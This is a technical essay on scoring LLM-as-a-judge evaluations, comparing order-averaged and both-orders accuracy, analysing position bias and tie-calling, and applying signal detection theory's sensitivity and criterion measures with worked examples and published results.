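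Tan and colleagues compare their scores with 50%, but a judge that tossed a coin would score 25% under their rule. They describe GPT-4o with a simple prompt as no better than random guessing, because it scored 50.86%, and most of their fine-tuned judges as well below the random baseline. The simple prompt offered no tie, so if GPT-4o always gave a usable verdict, between 51% and 75% of its individual verdicts were right, depending on how many of the remaining pairs were flips. A judge that consistently followed an irrelevant cue would be right about as often as the lower figure, but 75% is far better than guessing.

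In two other results from the same study, Mistral 7B came close to the empty strategies. With the simple prompt, it picked the first response in 624 of 700 verdicts and scored 7.43%. With a prompt that allowed ties, it called a tie in 618 of 700 and scored 6.57%. The strict rule's low score makes the bias toward the first response visible, whereas the more lenient order averaging would hide it by giving a judge that always picked the first response 50%.

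The 50% baseline does suit the reward models that Tan and colleagues tested. A reward model scores each response separately, so swapping the order normally changes nothing, and random scores would put the correct response ahead half the time. This complicates comparison with pairwise judges. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 62.29%, against 40.86% for the same-sized language model it was built on, but only the language model could lose points by changing its verdict when the order was swapped.

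In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Nandakishore (2026) tested strategies that ignore the quality of the responses on public benchmarks. Always choosing the first response scored exactly 50% on JudgeBench, where Tan and colleagues' rule would have given it zero. Choosing the longer response scored 46.7% on JudgeBench and 41.8% to 46.8% on three other sets of pairs, so the longer response was wrong slightly more often than right. Because this strategy doesn't depend on the order of the responses, it would still score 46.7% under both-orders accuracy, barring responses of equal length, and beat a coin flip by more than 20 points.

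The baseline also changes if one answer is right more often than the other. On HaluEval, where models say yes or no to whether a text contains made-up information, always giving the same answer scored 58.1% in Nandakishore's test, and one of the models did this. In pairwise judging, showing each pair in both orders prevents this, because each slot then holds the better response equally often.

The consistency expected by chance depends on how often a judge calls a tie. A judge that must pick a response and does so by coin toss agrees with itself across the two orders half the time. *mimeo* (2026), a study that turns experts' public writing into instructions for AI agents, notes that 50% is the wrong comparison once the judge can call a tie. A judge that ignored the responses and gave each of its three answers equally often would agree with itself on 33% of pairs. If it called a tie 90% of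 the time and split the rest evenly between the first and second positions, it would agree on 81.5%.

### Two judges whose ranking depends on the rule

This example uses two invented judges. Judge A is right 80% of the time in either order. Judge B is right 96.7% of the time when the better response is first and 43.7% of the time when it is second. Neither judge calls ties, and each judge's errors in one order are independent of its errors in the other.

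| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 0.80 × 0.80 = 64% | 0.967 × 0.437 = 42% |
| Wrong in both orders | 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% | 0.033 × 0.563 = 2% |
| Flips | 32% | 56% |
| Order-averaged accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| Both-orders accuracy | 64% | 42% |
| Accuracy with flips dropped | 94% | 96% |

Judge A leads judge B by 10 points under order averaging and by 22 under the strict rule. Dropping flips puts B ahead, even though B is less accurate and, as we will show with signal detection theory, no better than A at telling the responses apart.

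B gains because it favors the first slot so strongly. To be wrong in both orders, it would have to choose the second slot when the better response was in the first, which it does only 3.3% of the time. Nearly all its errors are therefore flips, which the rule deletes. The odds of being right on the remaining pairs are the odds in one order multiplied by the odds in the other. For A, that is 4 × 4 = 16. B's odds are 29.3 when the better response is first and 0.78 when it is second, which gives about 23.

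Dropping flips also leaves fewer pairs to score, 44% of the total for B and 68% for A. Reporting these percentages beside the accuracies would warn readers, but wouldn't make the two accuracies comparable.

The ranking of real judges also depends on the scoring rule. With a prompt that added a list of judging rules, GPT-4 was 83.7% accurate on LLMBar and gave the same verdict in both orders on 91.8% of pairs. With a more elaborate strategy, which also swapped the responses and asked for step-by-step reasoning, it was 83.0% accurate and gave the same verdict on 97.5% of pairs. If every output was a definite choice, the other scores can be calculated from these two figures, since both-orders accuracy equals accuracy minus half the disagreement rate.

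| GPT-4 on LLMBar | Order-averaged | Both-orders | Flips dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging rules only | 83.7% | 79.6% | 86.7% |
| Judging rules, swap and step-by-step reasoning | 83.0% | 81.8% | 83.8% |

The elaborate strategy turned flips into stable verdicts, some right and some wrong. It wins only under the strict rule.

Whitehouse and colleagues' results show a larger reversal in ranking. On PPE Correctness, Llama 3.1 8B scored higher than EvalPlanner on individual verdicts (54.4% correct against 52.7%) but lower on pairs judged correctly in both orders (30.2% against 37.3%).

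The choice of rule can also decide whether pairwise judging looks worse than scoring responses separately. Whitehouse and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter judge of each kind on the same data. On PPE Correctness, the judge that scored each response separately put the correct one ahead on 53.8% of pairs, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 39.1%. They conclude that separate scoring does better under the stricter measure. But half credit for the 9.4% of pairs on which the separate scores tied raises that judge to 58.5%, and order averaging gives the pairwise judge 58.8%, so the 15-point advantage comes entirely from refusing credit when the pairwise judge's verdict flips with the order.

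### How MT-Bench reached "over 80%" agreement

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which introduced both benchmarks, is the source of the widely quoted claim that GPT-4 agrees with humans more than 80% of the time, as often as humans agree with each other. On MT-Bench, six models answered 80 two-part questions, and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers and cast about 3,000 votes. Another 3,000 votes came from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compared two anonymous models on their own questions.

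Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders and declared a winner only if it preferred the same answer twice. Otherwise they recorded a tie. They calculated agreement twice, first with ties and inconsistent verdicts included, then using only votes in which both judges being compared had picked a winner.

| Who is compared | Ties and flips included | Ties and flips dropped |
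|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and humans, MT-Bench | 66% (1,343 votes) | 85% (859 votes) |
| Humans with each other, MT-Bench | 63% (721 votes) | 81% (479 votes) |
| GPT-4 and humans, Chatbot Arena | 64% (3,066 votes) | 87% (1,944 votes) |
| GPT-3.5 and humans, Chatbot Arena | 54% (3,061 votes) | 83% (1,567 votes) |
| Claude-v1 and humans, Chatbot Arena | 53% (3,062 votes) | 84% (1,475 votes) |
| Uniform random choice | 33% | 50% |

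The MT-Bench rows cover the first part of each question, and GPT-4's figures for the second part are the same. The quoted figure therefore excludes flips and ties, and including them lowers it to 66%. The two percentages and their vote counts imply that GPT-4 and the humans agreed on only about a third of the 484 excluded votes.

Zheng and colleagues published both calculations, and on either one GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other. But GPT-4 matched a person's verdict on about two pairs out of three, not on more than four out of five.

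Zheng and colleagues explain that agreement between individual humans is also an easy standard for a judge to meet. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people. They therefore calculate how often an individual human agrees with the human majority, and treat this as the ceiling for any judge. GPT-4 is 5 points below the ceiling of 90% without ties, and 15 points below the ceiling of 81% with ties.

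Dropping flips made the judges look more alike than they were. On Chatbot Arena, the three AI judges were within 4 points of each other on the remaining votes, but 11 points apart when all votes counted. Zheng and colleagues attributed this to GPT-4 picking a winner more often and having less position bias. In a separate test on pairs of very similar answers, GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65.0% of the time, GPT-3.5 46.2% and Claude-v1 23.8%.

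The lower figures may slightly understate agreement, because people and GPT-4 didn't use ties in the same way. People were asked on the voting page to use the tie button sparingly, while GPT-4 was given a tie every time it contradicted itself. If a person had picked a winner on such a pair, the vote counted as a disagreement, even though one of GPT-4's two verdicts matched it.

Under this version of the rule, a judge that tossed a coin in each order would tie on half the pairs and choose each response on a quarter. If humans call a tie on a share h of pairs, the chance level of agreement with them is 25% + h/4. With h at 20%, that is 30%, slightly below the 33% in the table.

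### Should a flip earn nothing?

A strong argument for both-orders accuracy is that it measures the judge's accuracy in the worst possible arrangement. If an opponent who knew the judge's verdicts in advance chose the order of every pair, the judge would be right only on the pairs it gets right in both orders. Both-orders accuracy can therefore never exceed the judge's accuracy in its weaker order. This matters whenever the order isn't random. A developer who always put the new model's response second would find that judge B recognised a real improvement only 43.7% of the time. The developer would see no sign of this in B's order-averaged accuracy of 70%, but would see it in B's both-orders accuracy of 42%.

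The strict score also matches the way many people use judges, which is to run both orders and act only when the judge picks the same response twice. Both-orders accuracy is then the share of pairs on which the evaluator acts correctly. A flip leads to no action, so it makes sense to give it no credit.

Order averaging can also miss an improvement that matters to anyone who needs a verdict to stay correct when the two answers are swapped. Whitehouse and colleagues trained one version of their 8-billion-parameter judge by rewarding it only when it was right in both orders. On PPE Correctness, its order-averaged accuracy was 58.3%, against 58.8% for the ordinary version, but its both-orders accuracy was 43.9%, against 39.1%.

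The main argument against the rule is that it mixes up accuracy, position preference and random variation. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time on every pair, in either order, and its errors are independent. It has no position preference, but it scores 81%. It would also score 81% if it were asked twice in the same order and had to be right both times, and 73% if it were asked three times and had to be right every time. The score falls because more right answers are required, not because of how the judge handles order.

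Both-orders accuracy also depends on whether a judge's errors fall on the same pairs in each order. Judge A is right 80% of the time in each order, and its both-orders accuracy is 64% because its errors are independent. With the same number of wrong verdicts, it would score 80% if it made the same errors in both orders and 60% if its errors never fell on the same pair. The strict rule therefore favors a judge that repeats its mistakes, even though an evaluator could spot flipped verdicts and send them to a human.

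Because both-orders accuracy favors stable errors, it can rank a judge with almost no ability above one with some. Nandakishore tested CLM, a model that assesses each response independently and flipped on 0.02% of items. It was right on 47.5% of JudgeBench pairs, which is statistically no better than chance. Qwen 3 8B was right on 61.1% but flipped on 21.9% of items across the benchmarks. If it flipped that often on JudgeBench, its both-orders accuracy would be about 50%, and its lead over CLM would shrink from 14 points to 3. At the 36.7% flip rate that Norman and colleagues measured for the same model on JudgeBench, it would score about 43% and fall behind CLM.

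Penalising flips also makes less sense when the evaluator will combine thousands of verdicts. Zheng and colleagues describe random ordering as a workable alternative at large scale, since a preference for one slot then helps each system about as often as it hurts. The four judges in *CodeHOI* changed their verdicts on up to a fifth of pairs, but the ratings built from each judge's verdicts ranked the model families in the same order.

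## Separating discrimination from position preference with signal detection theory

Suppose judge A has an order-averaged accuracy of 80% and judge B has 70%, but both are equally good at telling a better response from a worse one. B scores 10 points lower only because it favors the first slot. Signal detection theory gives each judge a sensitivity (d′), which measures how well it tells responses apart, and a criterion (c), which measures how strongly it favors a slot. The theory dates from the 1950s, and David Green and John Swets set it out in a 1966 textbook. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999) explain how to calculate its measures and refer readers to that book and a later one by Macmillan and Creelman.

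### A noisy difference and a cut-off

Signal detection theory assumes that the judge forms an impression of each response's quality with some random error, and that these errors follow a normal distribution with the same standard deviation for every response. d′ is the average gap between the judge's impressions of the better and the worse response, divided by that standard deviation.

The judge subtracts its impression of the second response from its impression of the first, and answers "first" if the result is above a cut-off, k. If k is zero, the judge favors neither slot. If k is negative, it sometimes answers "first" even though the second response seemed slightly better.

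The √2 in the formulas below comes from this subtraction. Each impression has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent errors add, so the difference has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. The difference averages d′ when the better response is first and −d′ when it is second.

Let H be the rate at which the judge answers "first" when the better response is first, and F the rate at which it answers "first" when the better response is second. H counts correct verdicts and F counts errors. Write Φ(x) for the share of a normal distribution that lies below x standard deviations from its mean. Then:

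- H = Φ((d′ − k)/√2)
- F = Φ((−d′ − k)/√2)

The function z reverses Φ. It turns a share back into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.2) is −0.84. Applying it to both lines gives z(H) = (d′ − k)/√2 and z(F) = (−d′ − k)/√2. Subtracting the second from the first removes k and leaves √2 × d′, while adding them removes d′ and leaves −√2 × k. Therefore:

- d′ = [z(H) − z(F)]/√2
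- c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here c = k/√2 is the cut-off in units of the noise in the difference. The judge favors the first slot when c is negative and the second when c is positive.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.84 | −0.84 | 1.19 | 0 |
| Judge B | 0.967 | 0.563 | 1.84 | 0.16 | 1.19 | −1.00 |

If B's cut-off were zero, B would be right 80% of the time in either order, like A. An evaluator who assumed no position preference and converted B's order-averaged accuracy of 70% into a d′ would get 0.75 instead of 1.19.

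Some researchers leave out the √2. *The Effect of Instrumental Timbre on Interval Discrimination*, a study in which listeners picked the larger of two musical intervals, calculates d′ as z(H) − z(F), which would give both judges a d′ of 1.68. Leaving out the √2 doesn't affect the ranking of judges, but readers need to know which version a study uses before comparing its values with another's.

### Getting H and F from benchmark results

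To calculate H and F, an evaluator must know which slot held the better response on each trial. In the study of musical intervals, H is the score on trials where the first interval was larger, and F is one minus the score on trials where the second was larger.

Published results for judges often give accuracy in "order one" and "order two" instead, where order one may simply be the order in which the dataset stores the responses. These accuracies equal H and 1 − F only if the better response always comes first in order one. If it comes first in a share q of the pairs, and those pairs are no easier or harder than the rest, then:

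- Accuracy in order one = qH + (1 − q)(1 − F)
- Accuracy in order two = (1 − q)H + q(1 − F)

The next table shows what happens to judge B if an evaluator mistakes these accuracies for H and 1 − F.

| Better response is first in order one | Accuracy, order one | Accuracy, order two | Apparent d′ | Apparent c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On every pair | 96.7% | 43.7% | 1.19 | −1.00 |
| On 70% of pairs | 80.8% | 59.6% | 0.79 | −0.31 |
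| On half of pairs | 70.2% | 70.2% | 0.75 | 0 |

The last row doesn't show B's strong preference for the first slot. The same problem may affect the 67.4% and 42.3% that Whitehouse and colleagues reported for Llama 3.1 8B in the two orders of JudgeBench. If the correct response was always first in order one, these figures give a d′ of 0.18 and a c of −0.32. If it wasn't, both values are too close to zero, and the right ones can be calculated only from the individual verdicts.

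### What psychologists found in human forced choices

Order effects have been known since psychophysics began. Fechner found that people's comparisons of two weights depended on which weight they lifted first, and that the size of this effect changed between sessions for the same person. Later researchers often used forced choice with a random order, hoping that a preference for one position would cancel out.

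*Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds (d′)* explains that forced-choice results are unaffected by the observer's criterion only if the observer is equally likely to pick either interval when there is no signal. A neutral observer with a d′ of 1 is right about 76% of the time whichever interval contains the signal. A biased observer with the same d′ is right more often when the signal is in the preferred interval and less often when it is in the other. Judge B's preference for the first slot has this effect, raising its accuracy by 17 points when the better response is first and lowering it by 36 points when the better response is second.

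In *Bias and sensitivity in two-interval forced choice procedures*, Yeshurun, Carrasco and Maloney (2008) tested how often observers are neutral in practice by re-analyzing 17 forced-choice experiments from three laboratories, in which the two presentations came one after the other. They found little support for the common claims that this procedure is unbiased and that it leaves sensitivity unchanged.

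Yeshurun and colleagues also tested the √2 factor experimentally. If observers subtract one impression from another, z(H) − z(F) should be √2 times as large in a forced choice as in a task where they judge one presentation at a time. They compared forced choices with pairs of successive yes–no decisions that had the same timing, and rejected this prediction. Dividing a pairwise judge's result by √2 therefore may not give the d′ that the same model would show when it scores responses separately. Comparisons between pairwise judges are unaffected, since the same constant applies to all of them.

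In *Interval bias in 2AFC detection tasks* (2011), García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also re-analyzed published data and found order effects "strong and prevalent". They questioned the usual explanation, an off-center criterion. An observer who sometimes can't decide, and then guesses one interval more often than the other, also produces an order effect. H and F alone aren't enough to distinguish these two causes, so c measures the size of a position preference but not its cause. Giving the observer a third answer helps separate the two.

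In 2009, Rolf Ulrich and Dirk Vorberg examined how order effects influence estimates of the difference limen, roughly the smallest difference an observer can detect reliably. Researchers usually estimate it by plotting how often people judge one stimulus greater as its magnitude rises, and fitting a curve. Ulrich and Vorberg argued that fitting a single curve to data from both orders can seriously distort the estimate. They instead fitted one curve per order and averaged the two results. The curves can differ in location, which corresponds to a criterion, and in steepness, which means that the observer discriminates better in one order than in the other. A single d′ and c can't represent a difference in steepness.

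Ulrich and Vorberg required the two curves to average exactly 50% at the point where the stimuli are physically equal, and Ulrich later called this a tautology. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana accepted the separate curves but rejected the requirement in *Improving the estimation of psychometric functions in 2AFC discrimination tasks* (2011). Their counterexample was an illusion in which vertical lines look longer than horizontal ones. In earlier data covering both orders, people judged the vertical line longer 88–96% of the time when the lines were equally long. The two researchers instead let the data determine the point of apparent equality. They tested this by comparing vertical lines of various lengths with a 104-pixel horizontal line, with themselves as the only observers. Only their version fitted the results.

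The two camps had also disagreed about 2008 data that seemed to show larger difference limens in forced choice than in a task with a reminder of the standard. *Reminder and 2AFC tasks provide similar estimates of the difference limen* (2010) corrected an error in the forced-choice estimates, added a parameter to the fitted curves, and concluded that the two tasks give similar estimates.

As in the illusion, a pairwise judge may favor one of two equal options, for example by preferring the longer response in both orders when the gold labels rate the two equally good. Swapping the responses doesn't bring that pair to 50%, because the judge's preference follows the longer response instead of staying with one slot. Assuming that every equally good pair must average 50% would therefore be the same mistake as with the lines.

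### Why averaging the two orders still hides some ability

Evaluators often rank AI models with a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a score and converts the difference between two scores into a probability of winning. *DIAL* (2026), which calibrates AI judges against human preferences, traces order terms in such models back to Davidson and Beaver in 1977. Recent versions also estimate each judge's sensitivity, which some evaluators use to decide how much weight to give that judge. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens to that sensitivity when the order term is missing.

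Let x be how much better response A is than response B, γ the judge's sensitivity to that difference, and β its preference for the first slot. The logistic function σ(y) = 1/(1 + e⁻ʸ) turns any number into a probability. The judge picks A with probability σ(γx + β) if A is first and σ(γx − β) if A is second. In signal detection theory, γ corresponds to d′ per unit of quality difference, and β to the criterion with its sign reversed.

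Liu and colleagues define D as the judge's net preference for the first slot when the responses are equally good. It is the probability of picking the first response minus the probability of picking the second:

D = σ(β) − σ(−β) = tanh(β/2)

D is 0 for a neutral judge, 1 for a judge that always picks the first of two equal responses, and −1 for one that always picks the second.

Suppose the evaluator averages over both orders. The probability of picking the better response is then m(x) = ½[σ(γx + β) + σ(γx − β)]. The shrinkage factor follows in four steps:

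1. When x = 0, the two terms are (1 + D)/2 and (1 − D)/2. They average ½, so the direction of the position preference has cancelled out.
2. The slope of σ is σ(1 − σ), so each term rises at the rate γ × (1 + D)/2 × (1 − D)/2 = γ(1 − D²)/4. Their average, m, rises at that rate too.
3. Sensitivity is the slope of the log-odds, log[m/(1 − m)], and this equals the slope of m divided by m(1 − m). With m at ½, the divisor is ¼.
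4. The apparent sensitivity is therefore γ(1 − D²).

| How often the judge picks the first of two equal responses | D | Apparent sensitivity as a share of the true value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 100% |
| 55% | 0.1 | 99% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4% |

A judge with a strong position preference picks the same slot in both orders on most close pairs. After averaging, each of those pairs counts as half a win for each response, the same result as from a judge that couldn't tell them apart. A mild preference lowers the apparent d′ only slightly, but a strong one makes a capable judge look almost incapable. Judge B's apparent d′ of 0.75 was too low for this reason. With normal noise and responses of nearly equal quality, averaging multiplies d′ by e^(−c²/2), or 61% for a c of −1.

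The factor 1 − D² is exact only when the responses are equally good, and approximate when the pairs are close. Liu and colleagues prove that the fitted sensitivity is too low for any mixture of quality gaps, unless every gap is zero or β is zero. Unbalanced orders can lower it much further. In one of their calculations β is 1, so the fit would recover about 79% of the true sensitivity for close pairs in balanced orders. With the better response first in only 40% of comparisons, it recovers 53%.

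### Testing the factor on real judges

Liu and colleagues tested the formula on another team's released verdicts, which came from 18 judges on 990 questions. Each question had responses from a different pair of AI models. On 594 questions, they estimated every judge's position effect and the AI models' scores. On another 198, they fitted each judge's sensitivity twice, once without a position term and once with the position effect already estimated. If the formula is right, the first sensitivity divided by the second should be close to 1 − D².

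Across the 15 judges with usable ratios, the logarithms of the observed and predicted ratios correlated at 0.99, and the observed ratios were on average 1.03 times the predictions (95% interval 0.98 to 1.08). Adding the position effect raised the estimated sensitivity of 14 judges, including Llama 4 Scout, whose estimate rose from 0.36 to 0.67.

The correlation is limited evidence for the model because both fits use the same verdicts and the factor follows mathematically from the logistic model. The test mainly shows that real position preferences carry over to new questions in roughly the way the model assumes. Because these judges' true sensitivities are unknown, Liu and colleagues also ran simulations with known sensitivities. With 10,000 verdicts, adding a position term cut the typical error in estimated sensitivity from 0.19 to 0.05.

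Averaging matched pairs of verdicts, as many evaluators do, left the median judge in the real data with 93% of its position-adjusted sensitivity. Llama 4 Scout kept only 54%. The loss is small for most judges but larger for those with strong position preferences, so a rule that discards judges with low sensitivity will penalize them most. On UltraFeedback, another of Liu and colleagues' four datasets, the adjustment moved Mixtral 8x7B from 19th to 15th out of 20 judges. It changed which judges ranked in the bottom three on three of the four datasets.

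The adjustment doesn't help with every judge. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B chose the first response in more than 99% of its verdicts on pairs shown in both orders, and its sensitivity in the held-out test was zero even with the position effect included. Its verdicts contain almost no evidence about whether it can tell good responses from bad.

The position term also changed how Liu and colleagues ranked six AI models using verdicts from 20 judges on MT-Bench. Without the term, claude-v1 came first and GPT-4 second. Adding it swapped the two, and the full ranking then matched one based on 1,689 human votes. This is encouraging, though the unadjusted ranking already agreed with the human one on the other four models. The adjusted scores predicted individual human votes only slightly better, with a log loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.560 instead of 0.569.

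A position preference alters the scores of AI models mainly when the orders are unbalanced. Liu and colleagues prove that if each judge sees every comparison equally often in both orders, a small preference β shifts the scores by an amount that depends on β², which is much smaller than β. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found an imbalance in a different set of MT-Bench verdicts, where claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first. A similar imbalance in the verdicts that Liu and colleagues used could explain the change at the top. Katoch and colleagues estimate a slight preference for the second slot, but the 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, so the estimate doesn't establish a general preference for either slot.

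Position is unusually easy to separate from quality because an evaluator can put the same response in either slot, whereas the model that wrote it is fixed. Liu and colleagues also estimate each judge's preference for responses from its own model family, and show that this estimate can fail if all the judges and all the models under test come from the same two families. In that case, a real difference in quality, offset by the judges' preferences for their own families, can produce the same verdicts as no difference and no preference.

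### Checking the noise and the effect of temperature

An evaluator can test the assumption of normal, equal noise if the judge reports a graded confidence that the first response is better. The evaluator sets several confidence cutoffs and counts a verdict as "first" when the confidence is above the cutoff, so each cutoff gives one pair of H and F. If the assumption holds, plotting z(H) against z(F) produces a straight line with a slope of 1.

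In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) ran this kind of test on factual question answering, not pairwise judging. Three small open models answered questions from two datasets at seven temperatures, producing 168,000 answers. The evidence was the probability a model assigned to its own answer, and sensitivity was how well that probability separated right answers from wrong ones. The slope was below 1 in all 42 conditions, which means the evidence varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. For the instruction-tuned models, Cacioli found signs that the distributions were not normal.

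Pairwise judging is partly protected from unequal noise. Even if the judge's impressions of better responses vary more than its impressions of worse ones, each pair contains one of each, so the difference between the two impressions has the same spread in both orders. The formulas are inaccurate if the spread depends on the order, for instance if the judge assesses a strong response less consistently after reading a weak one.

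Cacioli also tested whether temperature changes only the criterion, much as rewards and penalties shift a human observer's criterion without changing what the observer can perceive. Raising the temperature moved the criterion, but it also made the evidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The answers got worse, with one model's accuracy on trivia questions falling from 59.2% at a temperature of 0.1 to 33.6% at 2. Temperature therefore isn't equivalent to rewards and penalties for a human observer, because it changes which answer the model writes as well as how confident it is.

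If a pairwise judge gives its verdict immediately, as a single token, doubling the temperature should halve both γ and β in the logistic model, because temperature divides the log-odds. The ratio β/γ, which is the quality advantage the second response needs for an even chance of winning, stays the same. If the judge writes an explanation first, temperature can change the explanation too, and this calculation no longer holds.

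### Criteria that vary and pairs that differ

Reporting a single c assumes that the judge keeps the same cut-off throughout. In *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, human observers had almost no overall bias (c = 0.03), but their bias varied with the previous trial. They leaned towards the first interval after correctly choosing the first (c = −0.19) and towards the second after correctly choosing the second (c = 0.25). An AI judge that works through a batch of pairs, rather than handling each in a separate request, also has previous verdicts to react to, so an evaluator should check whether its verdicts depend on the preceding ones.

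The criterion can also differ from pair to pair. Yagubyan found no significant overall preference for the first slot in GPT-4.1-mini, but significantly lopsided verdicts on 24 of 29 individual questions. Some of this imbalance may reflect a real preference for one of the responses. If the criterion varies at random, the variation acts as extra noise. When it varies as much as the difference itself, both d′ and c come out about 29% too small.

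Mixing easy and hard pairs causes a similar problem. Suppose a judge has a c of −1 on every pair, but can't tell the responses apart on half of the pairs (d′ = 0) and easily can on the other half (d′ = 2.83). Over the whole set, H is 92% and F is 50%, which gives a c of −0.70 and a d′ of 0.99, even though the average d′ of the pairs is 1.41. Values of d′ from different benchmarks therefore depend on the mix of pairs as well as the judge.

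Some of what counts as noise in the theory isn't random. A judge at temperature zero may give the same verdict every time and still be wrong on a fifth of the pairs. Its d′ then describes how consistently the judge is right across different pairs, and repeating the requests won't raise d′.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that position bias is most pronounced when two responses are close in quality. This need not mean that the criterion changes. The next table keeps c at −1 and varies only how easily the judge can tell the responses apart:

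| d′ | Accuracy, better response first | Accuracy, better response second | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no visible difference) | 84% | 16% | 73% |
| 1.19 | 97% | 44% | 56% |
| 2.5 | 99.7% | 78% | 22% |
| 3.5 | 99.97% | 93% | 7% |

A constant criterion therefore produces ten times as many flips on indistinguishable pairs as on easy ones. To find out whether the position preference itself grows with difficulty, an evaluator should group the pairs by a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts, such as human voting margins, and calculate c for each group.

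### Perfect scores and preferences for a label

If a judge answers "first" on every pair where the better response is first, H is 1 and z(H) is infinite. Cacioli uses the log-linear correction, which adds 0.5 to the count of "first" answers and 1 to the number of trials for both H and F. A judge that answers "first" on 50 out of 50 such pairs then gets an H of 50.5/51, or 0.990, and a z(H) of 2.33. With 500 out of 500, z(H) is 3.09. The raw rate is 1 in both cases, so part of any difference in d′ between two such judges comes from the number of trials.

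Suppose a judge answers "first" on all 100 trials, and the better response is first in 50 of them and second in the other 50. Its d′ is zero after the correction. If it correctly answers "second" just once, its d′ rises to 0.31. When rates are this extreme, evaluators should publish the counts and treat d′ as a rough figure.

The criterion also reflects preferences unrelated to position. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, asked models yes–no questions about whether an action was worthwhile and found that most said yes too rarely. They then reversed the wording, so that "no" meant the action was worthwhile. Of 16 models, four mainly preferred the word "no", while the other 12 were still reluctant to endorse the action.

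The same ambiguity arises with pairwise judges if the first response is always labeled "A". A negative c may come from a preference for the first slot or for the letter "A". An evaluator can separate the two by running some pairs with the labels exchanged and the responses in the same order. If the effects add, c is their sum under the usual labels and the slot effect minus the letter effect under the exchanged ones.

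The criterion, c, is easier to interpret for a pairwise judge than on an ordinary yes–no benchmark because it has a natural zero, where the judge is equally accurate whichever slot holds the better response. Dong and colleagues warn that on yes–no benchmarks the criterion depends on each benchmark's mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks don't share a zero. Even for a pairwise judge, the size of c still depends on how noisy the judge is on a particular set of pairs.

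### When d′ is the wrong target

Dong and colleagues' results suggest that it can be useful to know whether a model's errors come from its sensitivity or its criterion. On a benchmark of tool use, Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma called tools too rarely and Phi too often. By adjusting models' internal activations, they could move the criterion without a significant change in sensitivity. Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity and also moved the criterion. The study did not test pairwise judging, but if pairwise judges behave similarly, a developer may be able to correct a position preference without changing how well the judge tells responses apart.

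A developer who plans to correct the position preference, or who can read a graded score and move the cut-off, should compare candidate judges by d′, on which A and B score the same. But for someone who has to use the judge as it is, position preference lowers accuracy. With the responses in random order, B is right only 70% of the time, despite its d′ of 1.19. If the judge returns only a winner, asking for both orders doesn't recover the 10 points lost to position preference, because B contradicts itself on 56% of pairs and the user still has to guess on those.

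In that case, the right measure is accuracy under the conditions of use, including the order in which responses will appear. If the better response comes first in 80% of pairs, B is right on 86% of pairs, while A stays at 80%. B is more accurate than A as long as the better response comes first in more than about 68% of pairs.

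## Scoring ties: what a "no difference" answer reveals

The d′ and c of signal detection theory describe a judge that always picks a winner. Many judges are also allowed to call a tie, and some do so far more often than others. In one comparison by Ai and colleagues, GPT-5.4 called a tie on 3% of pairs and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 91%. The tie threshold, τ, is how large a difference a judge must detect before it picks a winner. Without an estimate of τ, an evaluator can't tell a judge that detects no difference from one that detects a difference but still calls a tie.

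### How psychology lost the third answer

When Fechner began his experiments with lifted weights in 1855, he required a verdict of "heavier" or "lighter" on every trial. He later discarded those experiments and adopted a method that allowed undecided answers, "having become convinced of its much greater advantages" (quoted in García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019, *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions*). He counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong, just as many evaluators now give half credit for a tie. Urban (1908), in *The Application of Statistical Methods to the Problems of Psychophysics*, treated "lighter", "heavier" and "equal" as separate answers and described how the probability of each changes with the difference between the weights.

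One objection to the "no difference" answer is that people can be more or less willing to use it, whatever they perceive. Samuel Fernberger was still writing about the dispute in 1930, but the option survived until signal detection theory took over. That theory gives the observer a single cut-off, so every impression falls on one side or the other. Greenberg tried to revive the option in 1965, and several others tried in the following decade, without lasting success.

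Researchers still kept telling people to guess when unsure, and so conceded that people can be unsure. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana also point out that people who supposedly never perceive equality in a forced choice report it without trouble when asked whether two stimuli are the same or different. They can do this even if they are told the question only after the stimuli have gone, so they can't have prepared a different way of judging for each task.

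Instructions still affect answers under forced choice. In two studies from 2012, researchers told people which answer to give whenever they were uncertain. People judged which of two events came first in one study, and whether a mark lay left or right of the middle in the other. Changing the instruction moved the apparent moment of simultaneity, or the apparent middle, from one side of the true value to the other.

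### Guesses that look like a position preference

García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana's indecision model has two cut-offs instead of one, and observers can't decide in the zone between them. There they answer "equal" if that answer is allowed and guess if they have to choose. The guesses need not split evenly between first and second.

Suppose a judge has a d′ of 0.595 and an undecided zone from −0.595 to 0.595, so it favours neither slot. With ties allowed, it is right on 50% of pairs, calls a tie on 30% and is wrong on 20%, in either order. If it can't call a tie and always guesses the first slot when undecided, it is right on 80% of pairs when the better response is first and on 50% when it is second. These figures give a c of −0.42, which looks like a clear preference for the first slot.

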